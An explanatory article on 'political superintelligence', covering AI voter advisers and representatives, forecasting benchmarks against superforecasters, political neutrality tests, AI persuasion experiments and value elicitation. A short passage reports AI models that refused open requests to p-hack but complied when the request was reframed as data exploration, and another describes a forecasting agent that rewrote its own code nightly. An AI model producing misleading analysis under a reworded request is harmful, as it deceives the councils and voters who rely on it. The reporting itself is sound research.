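# Political superintelligence and the elicitation of political values

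## What political superintelligence means

Political superintelligence is the idea that artificial intelligence could do political work better than people can. This work includes informing and representing voters, drafting laws and, in the most ambitious versions of the idea, making the decisions. The phrase came into wider use in March 2026, when Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, used it in an essay for Free Systems, his research lab. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced it to more readers in *Import AI 451*, an issue of his newsletter.

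In Free Systems' essay *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall defines political superintelligence as tools that give voters, politicians and public bodies a clearer view of the world and of the tradeoffs they face, and make them better at challenging power and getting things done. He expressly rules out a system that "magically solves politics for us". People stay in charge under this definition, although Hall allows that AI agents might one day serve as policymakers alongside human supervisors.

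In its stronger sense, the term means a single system that makes political decisions itself, better than any human could. Others imagined such a system long before Hall's essay. In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, the computer scientist Umberto Grandi (2018) observed that most press articles about AI in elections considered only central algorithms that would turn citizens' preferences and behaviour into collective decisions. He traced that vision to Isaac Asimov's 1955 short story "Franchise".

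The two senses require different evidence. A tool in Hall's sense succeeds if the people who use it understand more and act better, and they can stop using it when it fails. A system in the stronger sense has to be right when nobody can overrule it. It also needs legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others. Skill does not give it that right, just as expertise in economics does not give an economist the right to tax people.

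### From adviser to ruler

A city deciding what to do about cars in its centre can charge drivers to enter, ban cars there, or do nothing.

An AI adviser would help a resident work out which option to support. Some voters already use AI this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, a blogger preparing for the June 2026 California primary describes giving Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a short description of their politics and favourite political writers. The blogger asked Claude to list each candidate's policies and endorsements, pick out the differences that mattered, and offer advice. The blogger denies that AI can decide better than the voter and claims only that it makes an hour of research much faster.

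An AI that only advises voters can still move votes in a direction nobody chose. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment from the last week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. Researchers asked five AI models from three companies which party a voter should support, and the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party when the voter's profile had left-leaning policy positions. Hall, who worked on the study, told Dave Gilson in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (2026) that this happened because Japan's major news outlets block AI models from their content, while the party runs a large newspaper with open archives.

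An AI representative goes further: it is an AI agent instructed to speak, bargain or vote for one particular person, its principal. On the question of cars, it might cast the resident's vote while the resident was at work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that such proxies may appear first outside government, for instance casting the shareholder votes that investment funds control. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI representative and having these agents vote on every piece of legislation. Citizens would decide how much freedom to allow their agents and when to step in themselves. Lavi also names a political difficulty that may be the plan's worst: only people with power could set up the system, and it would take their power away.

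AI representatives become legislators when they meet in a chamber where they can draft proposals, amend them and form coalitions. One resident's agent might accept a ban on cars if other agents back an exemption for delivery vans. Hall has run small chambers of this kind, including one with his students' agents, and says the work is at an early stage.

An AI ruler would pick the policy, and the city would have to comply. Only this role needs the stronger sense of political superintelligence. Nobody has tried it. The nearest cases are the "AI politicians" listed in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), including SAM in New Zealand and Leader Lars in Denmark. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. The same paper cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which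 a quarter favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The election results are weak evidence of how voters would respond to a capable system, because these candidacies were closer to publicity than to government. But they do suggest that survey answers are a poor guide to how people vote.

Evidence about one role seldom settles questions about another. A model that accurately forecasts how a charge would change traffic would be a useful adviser, but it could still misjudge how a given resident would vote. A representative that votes exactly as its principal would may negotiate badly. Even if a whole chamber of agents bargained very well, that would leave open why anyone should obey the result. Hall's boldest claim, that AI could give every person access to a sort of political superintelligence, concerns advisers and representatives.

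### Hall's three layers

Hall starts with the printing press, which the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and political thinker, credited with the rise of modern democracy because it "multiplies indefinitely, and at a small expense, copies of any work". Hall argues that AI makes intelligence cheap, as printing did information, because it can find information for people, analyse it and help them understand it. He reasons that if cheap information could remake society, cheap intelligence should do so more dramatically. He divides the work of achieving political superintelligence into three layers.

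The information layer covers what voters and governments know. Hall's main evidence is a study from before AI, in which James Snyder and David Strömberg found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less by party, and legislators worked harder. Hall expects AI to multiply such effects, and to help governments spot problems and deliver services. He is extrapolating from newspapers, which give all their readers the same articles, to chatbots, which write a new answer for each user. The Japanese experiment shows how much those answers can depend on which websites are open.

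The representation layer addresses what political scientists call the monitoring problem. Voters have no time to watch their representatives, who are then free to follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests, grandstand, or get lazy. Gilson records Hall's example of the local school board, which a small and rather extreme minority can capture because everyone else is too busy to attend. An AI representative could follow every meeting, flag the decisions that affect the person it represents, file public comments, and suggest how to vote. It could also claim benefits that the person had never applied for. Hall concedes that current agents are not good enough to do this. The views they express can shift as they work, and small changes in wording can trick them. They also run on infrastructure that AI companies control, so he asks what would happen if a citizen told an agent to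 file a complaint against the company that makes its model.

The governance layer concerns how people govern AI and the companies that build it. Better-informed voters and faithful AI representatives would both depend on systems owned by a few private companies. Several of these companies have published principles for their models. Hall thinks these principles are sincere but not binding, because each company interprets and enforces its own rules and can rewrite them at any time. He would like something like a constitutional convention, with external bodies able to check the companies. A company might agree to outside review if its competitors did too, as states do in arms control. Hall calls this layer the hardest and most speculative of the three. He also discloses consulting income from Meta, from the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm a16z, and from Forum AI.

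The governance layer exists because AI is controlled differently from printing. Many towns eventually had presses, and in theory each could print what it liked, whereas a handful of companies control the computing power behind the leading AI models. These companies can also alter a model remotely while people are using it, which no printer could do to a book already on someone's shelf. Hall notes that printing also brought wars, massacres and propaganda that took roughly two centuries to work through, and he doubts that there is as much time now.

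He also concedes that many political problems come from conflicts of values that no amount of intelligence can undo, which limits the whole idea. Suppose two residents of the city accept the same forecast, that a charge would clean the air but take money low-paid commuters can hardly spare. One resident cares more about the air, the other about the commuters. Better analysis can correct their mistakes about traffic, and it may find a discount that satisfies both. If no such compromise exists, somebody has to decide whose priority prevails, and an AI ruler would face the same choice.

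### Earlier proposals for software that votes

The idea of software that carries a citizen's vote predates language models. In the early 2000s, several advocates of electronic democracy proposed letting voters pass their votes to people they trusted, and *Delegative Voting* (2002) lists a number of these schemes. Rodriguez and Watkins (2009), in *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective*, automated this delegation. In their model, each of *n* citizens starts with 1/*n* of the voting power and is linked to other citizens. A link between citizens with political positions *x* and *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, has strength 1 − |*x* − *y*|. Citizens who don't vote pass their power along their links, in proportion to strength, until all of it reaches citizens who do. They simulated 1,000 artificial networks of 100 citizens each and concluded that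 this weighting let a small group of voters stand in for the full population. The method depends on their assumption that citizens tend to link to like-minded people.

In that scheme people still cast every vote. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, wanted software to work out the vote as well. His *Augmented Democracy* dates the idea to a conversation in January 2018. Each citizen would have a "digital twin" that predicted how they would vote on a bill, using questionnaires, their corrections and, with permission, data such as their reading habits. Hidalgo argued that direct democracy fails because citizens don't give it enough attention. When Madrid let its residents decide how to spend 30 million euros, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Grandi proposed very similar "voting avatars", also in 2018. Hidalgo wanted the experiments to be unofficial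 and non-binding. He thought the technology of the time was unfit for the job, noting that his Alexa could not understand song requests in his native Spanish, an obstacle that language models have since removed.

### Agents, profiles and values

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. By itself it returns only text. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that turns some of the text into actions. The software gives the model a task and a list of permitted actions, and the model writes out a choice, such as a search for the council's traffic study. The software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final output, such as a vote.

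The simplest way to make an agent represent someone is to put a description of that person in its prompt, the text that the model receives at each call. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall and two colleagues, explains how his team did this for a Stanford class. Their software stored each student's answers in a file and copied the file word for word into the agent's prompt. Every student's agent ran on the same model, without fine-tuning (further training that changes the model itself), and only a page or so of text was specific to the student.

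A resident can read such a profile, correct a line and see whether the next vote changes. But if the profile doesn't cover an issue, the model falls back on patterns from its training, which may not match the resident's views. The wording of the instructions also matters. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall reports that an AI adviser with the right prompt agreed with ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, on over 90% of 35 real proposals, but that small changes to the instructions disrupted this agreement.

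A preference ranks particular options, such as the charge over a ban and a ban over doing nothing. A value is the reason behind such rankings, and it applies to many choices. Two residents may both prefer the charge, one because it will clean the air and the other because the city needs the money. If the council then proposes to exempt electric cars, the first resident will probably approve and the second may well object, but an agent whose profiles record only their preferences can't predict that difference. Value elicitation means finding out what a person values, and how strongly, in a form that an AI system can act on.

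Aggregation turns many people's preferences, values or judgements into one collective decision, and an AI system can be better at estimating a collective ranking than at representing any individual. Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual choices correctly 69% to 76% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then scored each proposal by its win rate, the share of its pairings that it won:

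W_i = Σ_j w_ij / Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji)

Here w_ij is the number of times participants chose proposal *i* over proposal *j*. Votes from a random 5% of the participants gave a poor estimate of the whole group's win rates, with an R² (a measure of fit that reaches 100% when two sets of scores line up perfectly) of about 30%. Adding the models' predictions for some of the missing participants raised the R² to about 75%. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, so a good estimate of the win rates doesn't mean the model predicted each person's vote correctly.

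Someone building AI representatives for the city would first have to define what counts as doing the job well, because every later test depends on that definition. The builder would then have to learn what one resident values and check, on votes the agent has not seen, whether it chooses as the resident would. Many residents will have no settled view about cars, and the builder has to decide what an agent should do for them. It is worth combining the views of the whole city, or letting the agents bargain over exemptions and discounts, only after these steps. An agent that bargains comes under pressure from other agents and from the company that runs its model, so the builder must find ways to keep it loyal. The last question is how much authority the city should hand over, because the answer depends on how well the earlier steps have worked.

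## What would count as superhuman political judgement, and how far current systems get

A council deciding whether to charge drivers has to forecast how the charge would affect traffic, air quality and local shops. It has to weigh the effects against each other, for example cleaner air against the cost to low-paid commuters. It has to win enough agreement to pass the charge and keep it after the next election. It also needs the right to impose the charge on residents who still object. A claim that an AI system has better political judgement than any human could refer to any of these four parts, and it is much easier to check for some than for others.

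Forecasts are the easiest to check. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the charge will cut traffic by a tenth within a year scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A single score is weak evidence of skill, but luck tends to even out over hundreds of forecasts. "Better than any human" means having a lower average score than the best people answering the same questions at the same time with the same information.

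Weighing values can't be tested this way, because when two residents differ only in their priorities, no later event will show which of them was right. An AI system could still help each resident by tracking more of their commitments than they can themselves, noticing when two commitments conflict, and working out what their commitments imply for an unfamiliar proposal. A tester could score this work by asking the resident, once they had reflected, whether the system got it right. A high score would mean that the system served that resident's values well, but it wouldn't show whether those values were better than the other resident's. The claim that a system weighs values "better than any human" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies whose values count.

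A tester can measure agreement by how far people move towards a proposed charge after talking to an advocate, or by how many accept it after a mediator adds a discount for night-shift workers. An AI system could beat every human on both measures. But a good advocate may win more support for a bad charge than a poor advocate wins for a good one. A tester can't score the right to decide, because it isn't a skill.

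### The argument that political superintelligence is possible

The argument that AI could become better at political decisions than anyone alive starts from the premise that some of these decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how they were made. People differ in their ability to make the better decisions, and we can measure the difference. Nothing restricts this skill to humans, and AI has already overtaken people at other skills.

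The view that there is no independent standard is hard to maintain, because it implies that a fair vote makes its own result correct. Suppose the council votes fairly for a charge that raises no money, leaves the air as dirty as before and drives shops out of the centre. Every resident, including those who voted for the charge, would call the vote a mistake, because doing nothing would have been better by their own standards. Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes when majorities find the right answer, also assumes that there is one.

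Value pluralism limits this. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the view famous, and it holds that there are several genuine goods, that they conflict, and that no common scale ranks them. Pluralists can agree that the useless charge was a mistake. But where one option gives cleaner air and the other leaves commuters with more money, they deny that either must be better. If neither is, even a perfect judge could not find a better option. Pluralists can still use a weaker standard, by which one option is worse than another if it does no better on any value at stake and worse on at least one.

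The weaker standard covers only part of politics. Councils usually choose from a short list that officials drew up in a hurry. A system that could search thousands of combinations of zones, hours and discounts might often find one that everyone preferred to anything on the list. Once it had found those improvements, though, the remaining choices would be the ones people fight about. The argument therefore gives much stronger support to the possibility of superhuman skill at finding options than at choosing between them.

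Political skill is hard to measure because feedback on political decisions is slow. A chess program plays millions of games and learns the result of each, but a city introduces a charge once, and the effect on shops may take years to appear. In the meantime, fuel prices may change, a rail line may open or a recession may begin, and nobody can observe the same city without the charge. An official may therefore gain a reputation for good judgement mostly through luck.

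This also makes the skill harder to teach to a machine, because training needs feedback too. AI developers have partly got round the problem by testing models on past events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), forecasting start-ups give a model a snapshot of the data from before an event, score its prediction, change its instructions and run it again as often as they like. People can't repeat the exercise in this way because they remember the outcome. But the method works only for things that happened, so it can't score predictions about the effects of a policy that the city rejected.

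Even if a better judge existed, less able judges would have to recognise it. Advice that is wiser than anyone else's will sometimes look wrong to everyone else, who may be unable to tell it from a mistake. In some fields, people already cope with this by relying on track records. An airline passenger can't assess a pilot's technique but can look up the airline's safety record. Similarly, a council could trust an AI forecaster it didn't understand if the forecaster had a long record of scored predictions. Without such a record, the council would have to judge the system by how convincing it sounded, and experiments on persuasion suggest that this would be a poor guide.

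### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a form of government called futarchy to deal with the problem of recognition. His slogan for it is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which officials would calculate after the fact. The measure could include income, health, leisure, the environment or anything else voters cared about. Betting markets would determine which policies were likely to raise it.

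For the car charge, the council might vote on a formula such as

W = a × air quality + b × commuters' income + c × shops' takings

where a, b and c are weights that say how much each thing matters. Traders would bet on the future value of W in two markets. Bets in one market would count only if the city adopted the charge, and bets in the other only if it didn't. The city would refund the bets in whichever market didn't apply. If traders expected W to reach 104 with the charge and 101 without it, the city would adopt the charge. Traders who knew more than others would profit by correcting the price, so nobody would have to identify the best judge in advance.

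AI could remove some of the practical obstacles, because an AI forecaster will answer a conditional question on request. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains that prediction markets have been slow to offer such questions, partly because bets have to be refunded when the condition isn't met and partly because the questions attract fewer customers than sports betting.

Facts and values don't separate neatly. Few residents know how much income they would give up for cleaner air until they see a particular proposal, and if the formula produced a result that most of them hated, they would want to change the weights. Their values depend partly on which options they believe they have. Choosing what to measure also involves value judgements, because the best policy for average air quality across the city may not be the best one for its most polluted street. And the formula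 gives no weight to anything it omits, so a charge that relied on cameras tracking every car could raise W even if residents hated being tracked.

The factual side also presents a difficulty, because a market can forecast higher welfare if the city adopts the charge even when the charge would not cause it. Cities may adopt charges mainly when they are already prosperous. The Astral Codex Ten blogger gives the example of voters who elect Democrats because the economy is bad, after which the economy stays bad. A forecast conditional on a Democratic win would be gloomy even if the Democrats did no harm. One remedy is to forecast every combination of the relevant circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too much work for people but would only slightly increase the cost of using an AI system. At least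 one company does something similar, but the blogger knows of no studies of how well it works.

Hanson's split is still a useful rough division of labour. If a city can say what it wants, better forecasts will help it choose, so it matters how good AI forecasters are.

### Forecasting against the best humans

To count as superhuman at forecasting, an AI system would have to beat superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions concern the future value of a public statistic, such as a share price or an interest rate. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and many concern one-off events.

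The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5, then the best model in its sample, still clearly trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, and it may have caught up slightly earlier. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy the data could not distinguish from that of superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test therefore found no reliable difference, but this does not show that there is none.

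Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it points out that the human scores came from July 2024, when superforecasters answered largely alone and with little chance to update. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The institute had already listed the old baseline as a caveat and plans a new round. Good Judgment also suggested that AI systems might be copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

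Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the benchmark's data to calculate how a forecaster who simply copied the market price from the prompt would score. On ForecastBench's accuracy index, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would score about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill on these questions came from the market. The comparison with superforecasters is fair because they saw the prices too, but matching them on market questions means matching a fairly small improvement on the market price.

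A forecasting agent's rising score can mislead. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* (2026) describes an agent, built by Hall's lab, that forecast more than 30 contracts on Polymarket and rewrote its own code each night after reviewing its results. Its accuracy rose, but it had been wrong whenever it departed from the market price, and its revisions led it to copy the price. A council using this agent would learn nothing beyond the market price, which is already public.

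Tournaments with live human opponents avoid the problem of an old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026 the professionals won by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions (95% confidence interval −2.37 to 4.87), down from 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points. The table gives the bots' score against the professionals, where zero means equal performance.

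| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Compared individually, the professionals still look stronger than the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. By this test, AI is about as good as a strong human team but not yet better than every human.

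AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. As Hindustan Times notes, the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup tests forecasts only four months ahead. Luck, as well as skill, probably helps decide who wins any single contest with hundreds of entrants.

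Much of the AI systems' success comes from reading. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes its agent interpreting Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He had expected AI to be held back by its weaker sense of how things usually go. He now thinks human forecasters often rely on that sense in place of analysis they don't have time to do, while an AI agent can do the analysis.

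Hall proposed in his Free Systems essay that success at geopolitical forecasting and in prediction markets would be strong evidence of political reasoning. The tournaments provide only some of that evidence, because they mix geopolitics with questions about sport, technology and company results.

### From forecasts to policy advice

A council usually needs to know what will happen if it acts, rather than whether something will happen. AI is weaker, or at least less tested, on these conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on them about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about the work, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts the blogger consulted thought current systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they wouldn't guess whether the systems were ahead of the average clever person.

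The institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused, which they can't do with a real city. The test would show how much worse AI systems do on causal questions than on ordinary ones. A game is much simpler than a city, though, so a good result wouldn't prove that an AI system could predict the effects of a car charge.

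Long-range forecasts are even harder to assess, because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers. Hindustan Times cites a forecaster at the start-up Mantic who thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though he adds that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. New kinds of events are hard to forecast even over short periods. Top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Forecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar things happened before, but an unprecedented policy has few similar cases to start from.

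Policy analysis also involves choosing what to measure and how, and a willing assistant can be a liability here. Researchers at Free Systems found that AI models refused open requests to p-hack (try many analyses until one looks statistically significant) but complied when the same request was presented as legitimate exploration of the data. A transport department that wanted its charge to look successful could probably get a favourable study without openly asking for anything improper.

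Good analysis also needs good sources. In the Japanese experiment, AI models recommended the Communist Party without being able to compare it fairly with the alternatives. Besides missing the major newspapers, they could read very little from other parties, according to Free Systems. More intelligence wouldn't have helped much, because even a brilliant adviser will give lopsided advice after reading only one party's material. Free Systems also notes that the party held less than 1% of the seats in the lower house, but that alone doesn't make the advice wrong, since a left-wing voter may well agree with the party on most issues.

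Mantic, a forecasting company, gives its system paywalled datasets that general-purpose models can't easily reach, while a voter with an ordinary chatbot gets whatever is on the open web. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions got better at telling true information from false, by about as much as those who used a conventional web search. That is a respectable result for an adviser, but far from superhuman. Free Systems plans to extend the Japanese study to other democracies and to develop an audit of which sources AI models can reach when they advise voters.

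### Slant, and what neutrality would mean

An adviser with all the facts can still tilt its answer by deciding for itself how much each consideration matters. Researchers usually call this slant, and to measure it they need some idea of what an unslanted answer would look like. Even without one, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic run their own neutrality tests. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the companies' tests for using opaque methods, recognising only America's liberal–conservative divide, and never asking people to judge the answers.

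Academic definitions have had problems too. Westwood and colleagues asked people whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans, but an AI model could pass that test by refusing to answer anything. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured how many of the mainstream perspectives an answer included. An answer can always score higher by adding another perspective, even if nobody would want to read the result.

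Stray and colleagues define neutrality by the approval of people who disagree. For each answer y, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that it receives from the two sides of an issue. They keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, P, which means that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier where the two sides' approval is closest:

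y* = argmin over y in P of |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The frontier is meant to exclude answers that both sides dislike equally. A refusal that scored 0.3 with each side would be balanced, but it would rank below an answer that scored 0.6 with each.

The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit, ranging in tone from neutral to furious, about 20 divisive American issues. They collected the default answers of five AI models and had GPT-5.4 write three more answers to each question, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

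GPT's default answers had an average approval of 0.72 from the more liberal side and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also leaned liberal, by smaller margins. Grok's answers looked neutral, averaging 0.61 and 0.60, but on almost every issue some other answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The balanced answers scored 0.69 and 0.68, and were the neutral answer on 60% of the issues. People rated an answer that took their own side only about 0.75, so a balanced answer lost little approval from either side. People who disagree about a policy can therefore often approve of the same account of it.

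In one exception, conservatives' approval of an answer on abortion fell by 26% when it presented both sides instead of only their own. In another, a participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought there was only one side. Someone who thinks a policy is gravely wrong will not regard a paragraph in its favour as neutral. Under the definition, their objection counts only as disapproval.

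Both sides could also approve of an answer that is comforting but false. This is partly why the researchers chose issues that depend on values. They suggest that having to satisfy opponents should make answers more accurate, but they haven't tested this. Balanced approval is still a sensible aim for an adviser. A balanced answer about the car charge would give the best case for and against it, and the council would still have to vote.

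### Why persuasion is not judgement

AI's clearest political advantage over people is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 text conversations, run by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

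The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place still trailed it by 4.1 points. AI also outperformed professional fundraisers when each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control, while the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

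Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI systems' persuasive advantage. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

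The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most of the effect wore off. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A campaign that could reach voters repeatedly might sustain the effect, but it would first have to get them to sit through the conversations, which lasted 14 minutes in the experiment.

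These results don't measure judgement, because the researchers fixed each policy position in advance and scored persuaders on moving people towards it, whether or not the policy was wise. An AI system could persuade people to support the car charge and then persuade them to oppose it, without helping the council judge whether to adopt it. Forecasters, by contrast, are scored on whether they are right, even if nobody believes them.

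Listeners may mistake persuasiveness for good judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. A resident who discusses the charge with two AI advisers will therefore probably trust the more fluent one, regardless of which has its facts right. To learn which adviser to believe, the council would do better to record what each predicts for traffic, air quality and shops before the charge begins, then score the predictions a year later.

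## Learning one person's political values

An AI representative can't vote on the car charge without information about what its principal wants, no matter how good its forecasts of the charge are. The obvious way to get this information is to ask the principal.

Asking takes up people's time, though. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe the builder's problem as finding the method that keeps this sum as low as possible:

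α × effort + β × disagreement

Effort is the time and thought the person must put in. Disagreement is how far the agent's choices differ from the ones the person would have made. The weights α and β set how much each matters, and they depend on what the agent is for. A two-hour interview would be far too long for one vote on parking, but it could be worthwhile if the agent went on to cast thousands of votes.

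### Questionnaires and paired choices

The simplest method is to give everyone the same questionnaire. Voting advice applications, which match voters with parties or candidates, already do this. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, studied Smartvote, the main Swiss application, which around 20% of eligible voters used for the 2023 national election. It has 75 questions, and the candidates answer them too. On policy questions, the four possible answers from "no" to "yes" become 0, 25, 75 and 100. The software then calculates the distance between the voter and each candidate:

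d = √ Σ (w × (v − c))²

The sum runs over all the questions. v is the voter's answer, c is the candidate's, and w is a weight, normally 1, that the voter can raise or lower to show how much a question matters. The voter's list ranks the nearest candidates first. An AI representative could keep the same answers and weights as a profile of its principal.

A questionnaire reveals only the views its writers thought to ask about. Berdoz and colleagues found that selecting the Smartvote questions most favorable to a party could increase how often the software recommended that party by up to 261%. They consider such manipulation unlikely but serious. Questionnaire writers can also skew the result by accident, because an issue counts twice if two questions about it are nearly the same. For example, a profile built from four questions about pollution and one about bus fares could make a resident look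 like more of an environmentalist than they are.

Someone who can't say how strongly they agree with a statement may still know which of two policies they would rather have. Gudiño and colleagues' Brazilian data consisted of choices like this. Software can turn a person's choices into a score s for each policy using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing policy A over policy B is

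P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

If a resident's score is 1 for the charge and 0 for the ban, the model predicts that they will choose the charge about 73% of the time, which allows for inconsistent choices. Each choice takes seconds, but 20 policies make 190 pairs, so in practice the software has to predict most of a resident's choices from the few they have made.

The main weakness of paired choices is that they don't include the person's reasons. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone who likes articles about tennis may follow the professional game or want a better serve. Similarly, an agent can't predict a resident's vote on exempting electric cars just from their choice of the charge over the ban.

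### Choosing the next question

An adaptive system chooses each question based on the answers so far. Suppose an agent gives equal odds that its principal is cost-minded, and wants the city to run the charge as cheaply as possible, or equity-minded, and wants to protect the low-paid. It could ask whether the city should publish what the charge raises. If 90% of cost-minded people and 80% of equity-minded people would say yes, the agent will learn very little from the answer. It could instead ask whether everyone should pay the same, to save the expense of running a discount scheme. If 90% of cost-minded people but only 20% of equity-minded people would say yes, the agent will learn much more.

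Information theory puts a number on the difference. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a yes. H is 1 when the answer is a coin toss and 0 when it is certain. The information a question is expected to yield is the uncertainty of its answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew which type of person it was dealing with. (Cost-minded people don't all answer alike, so some would remain.)

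For the question about publishing the revenue, the overall chance of a yes is halfway between 90% and 80%, or 85%:

H(0.85) − ½ [H(0.9) + H(0.8)] = 0.6098 − ½ (0.4690 + 0.7219) ≈ 0.014 bits

For the question about equal payment, the overall chance of a yes is 55%:

H(0.55) − ½ [H(0.9) + H(0.2)] = 0.9928 − ½ (0.4690 + 0.7219) ≈ 0.40 bits

The agent can expect to learn nearly 28 times as much from the question about equal payment as from the one about publishing the revenue. If the principal says yes to equal payment, the chance that they are cost-minded rises from 50% to 82%, and if they say no, it falls to 11%. A yes to publishing the revenue would raise that chance only to 53%. A no would be more informative, lowering it to 33%, but the agent can expect that answer only 15% of the time.

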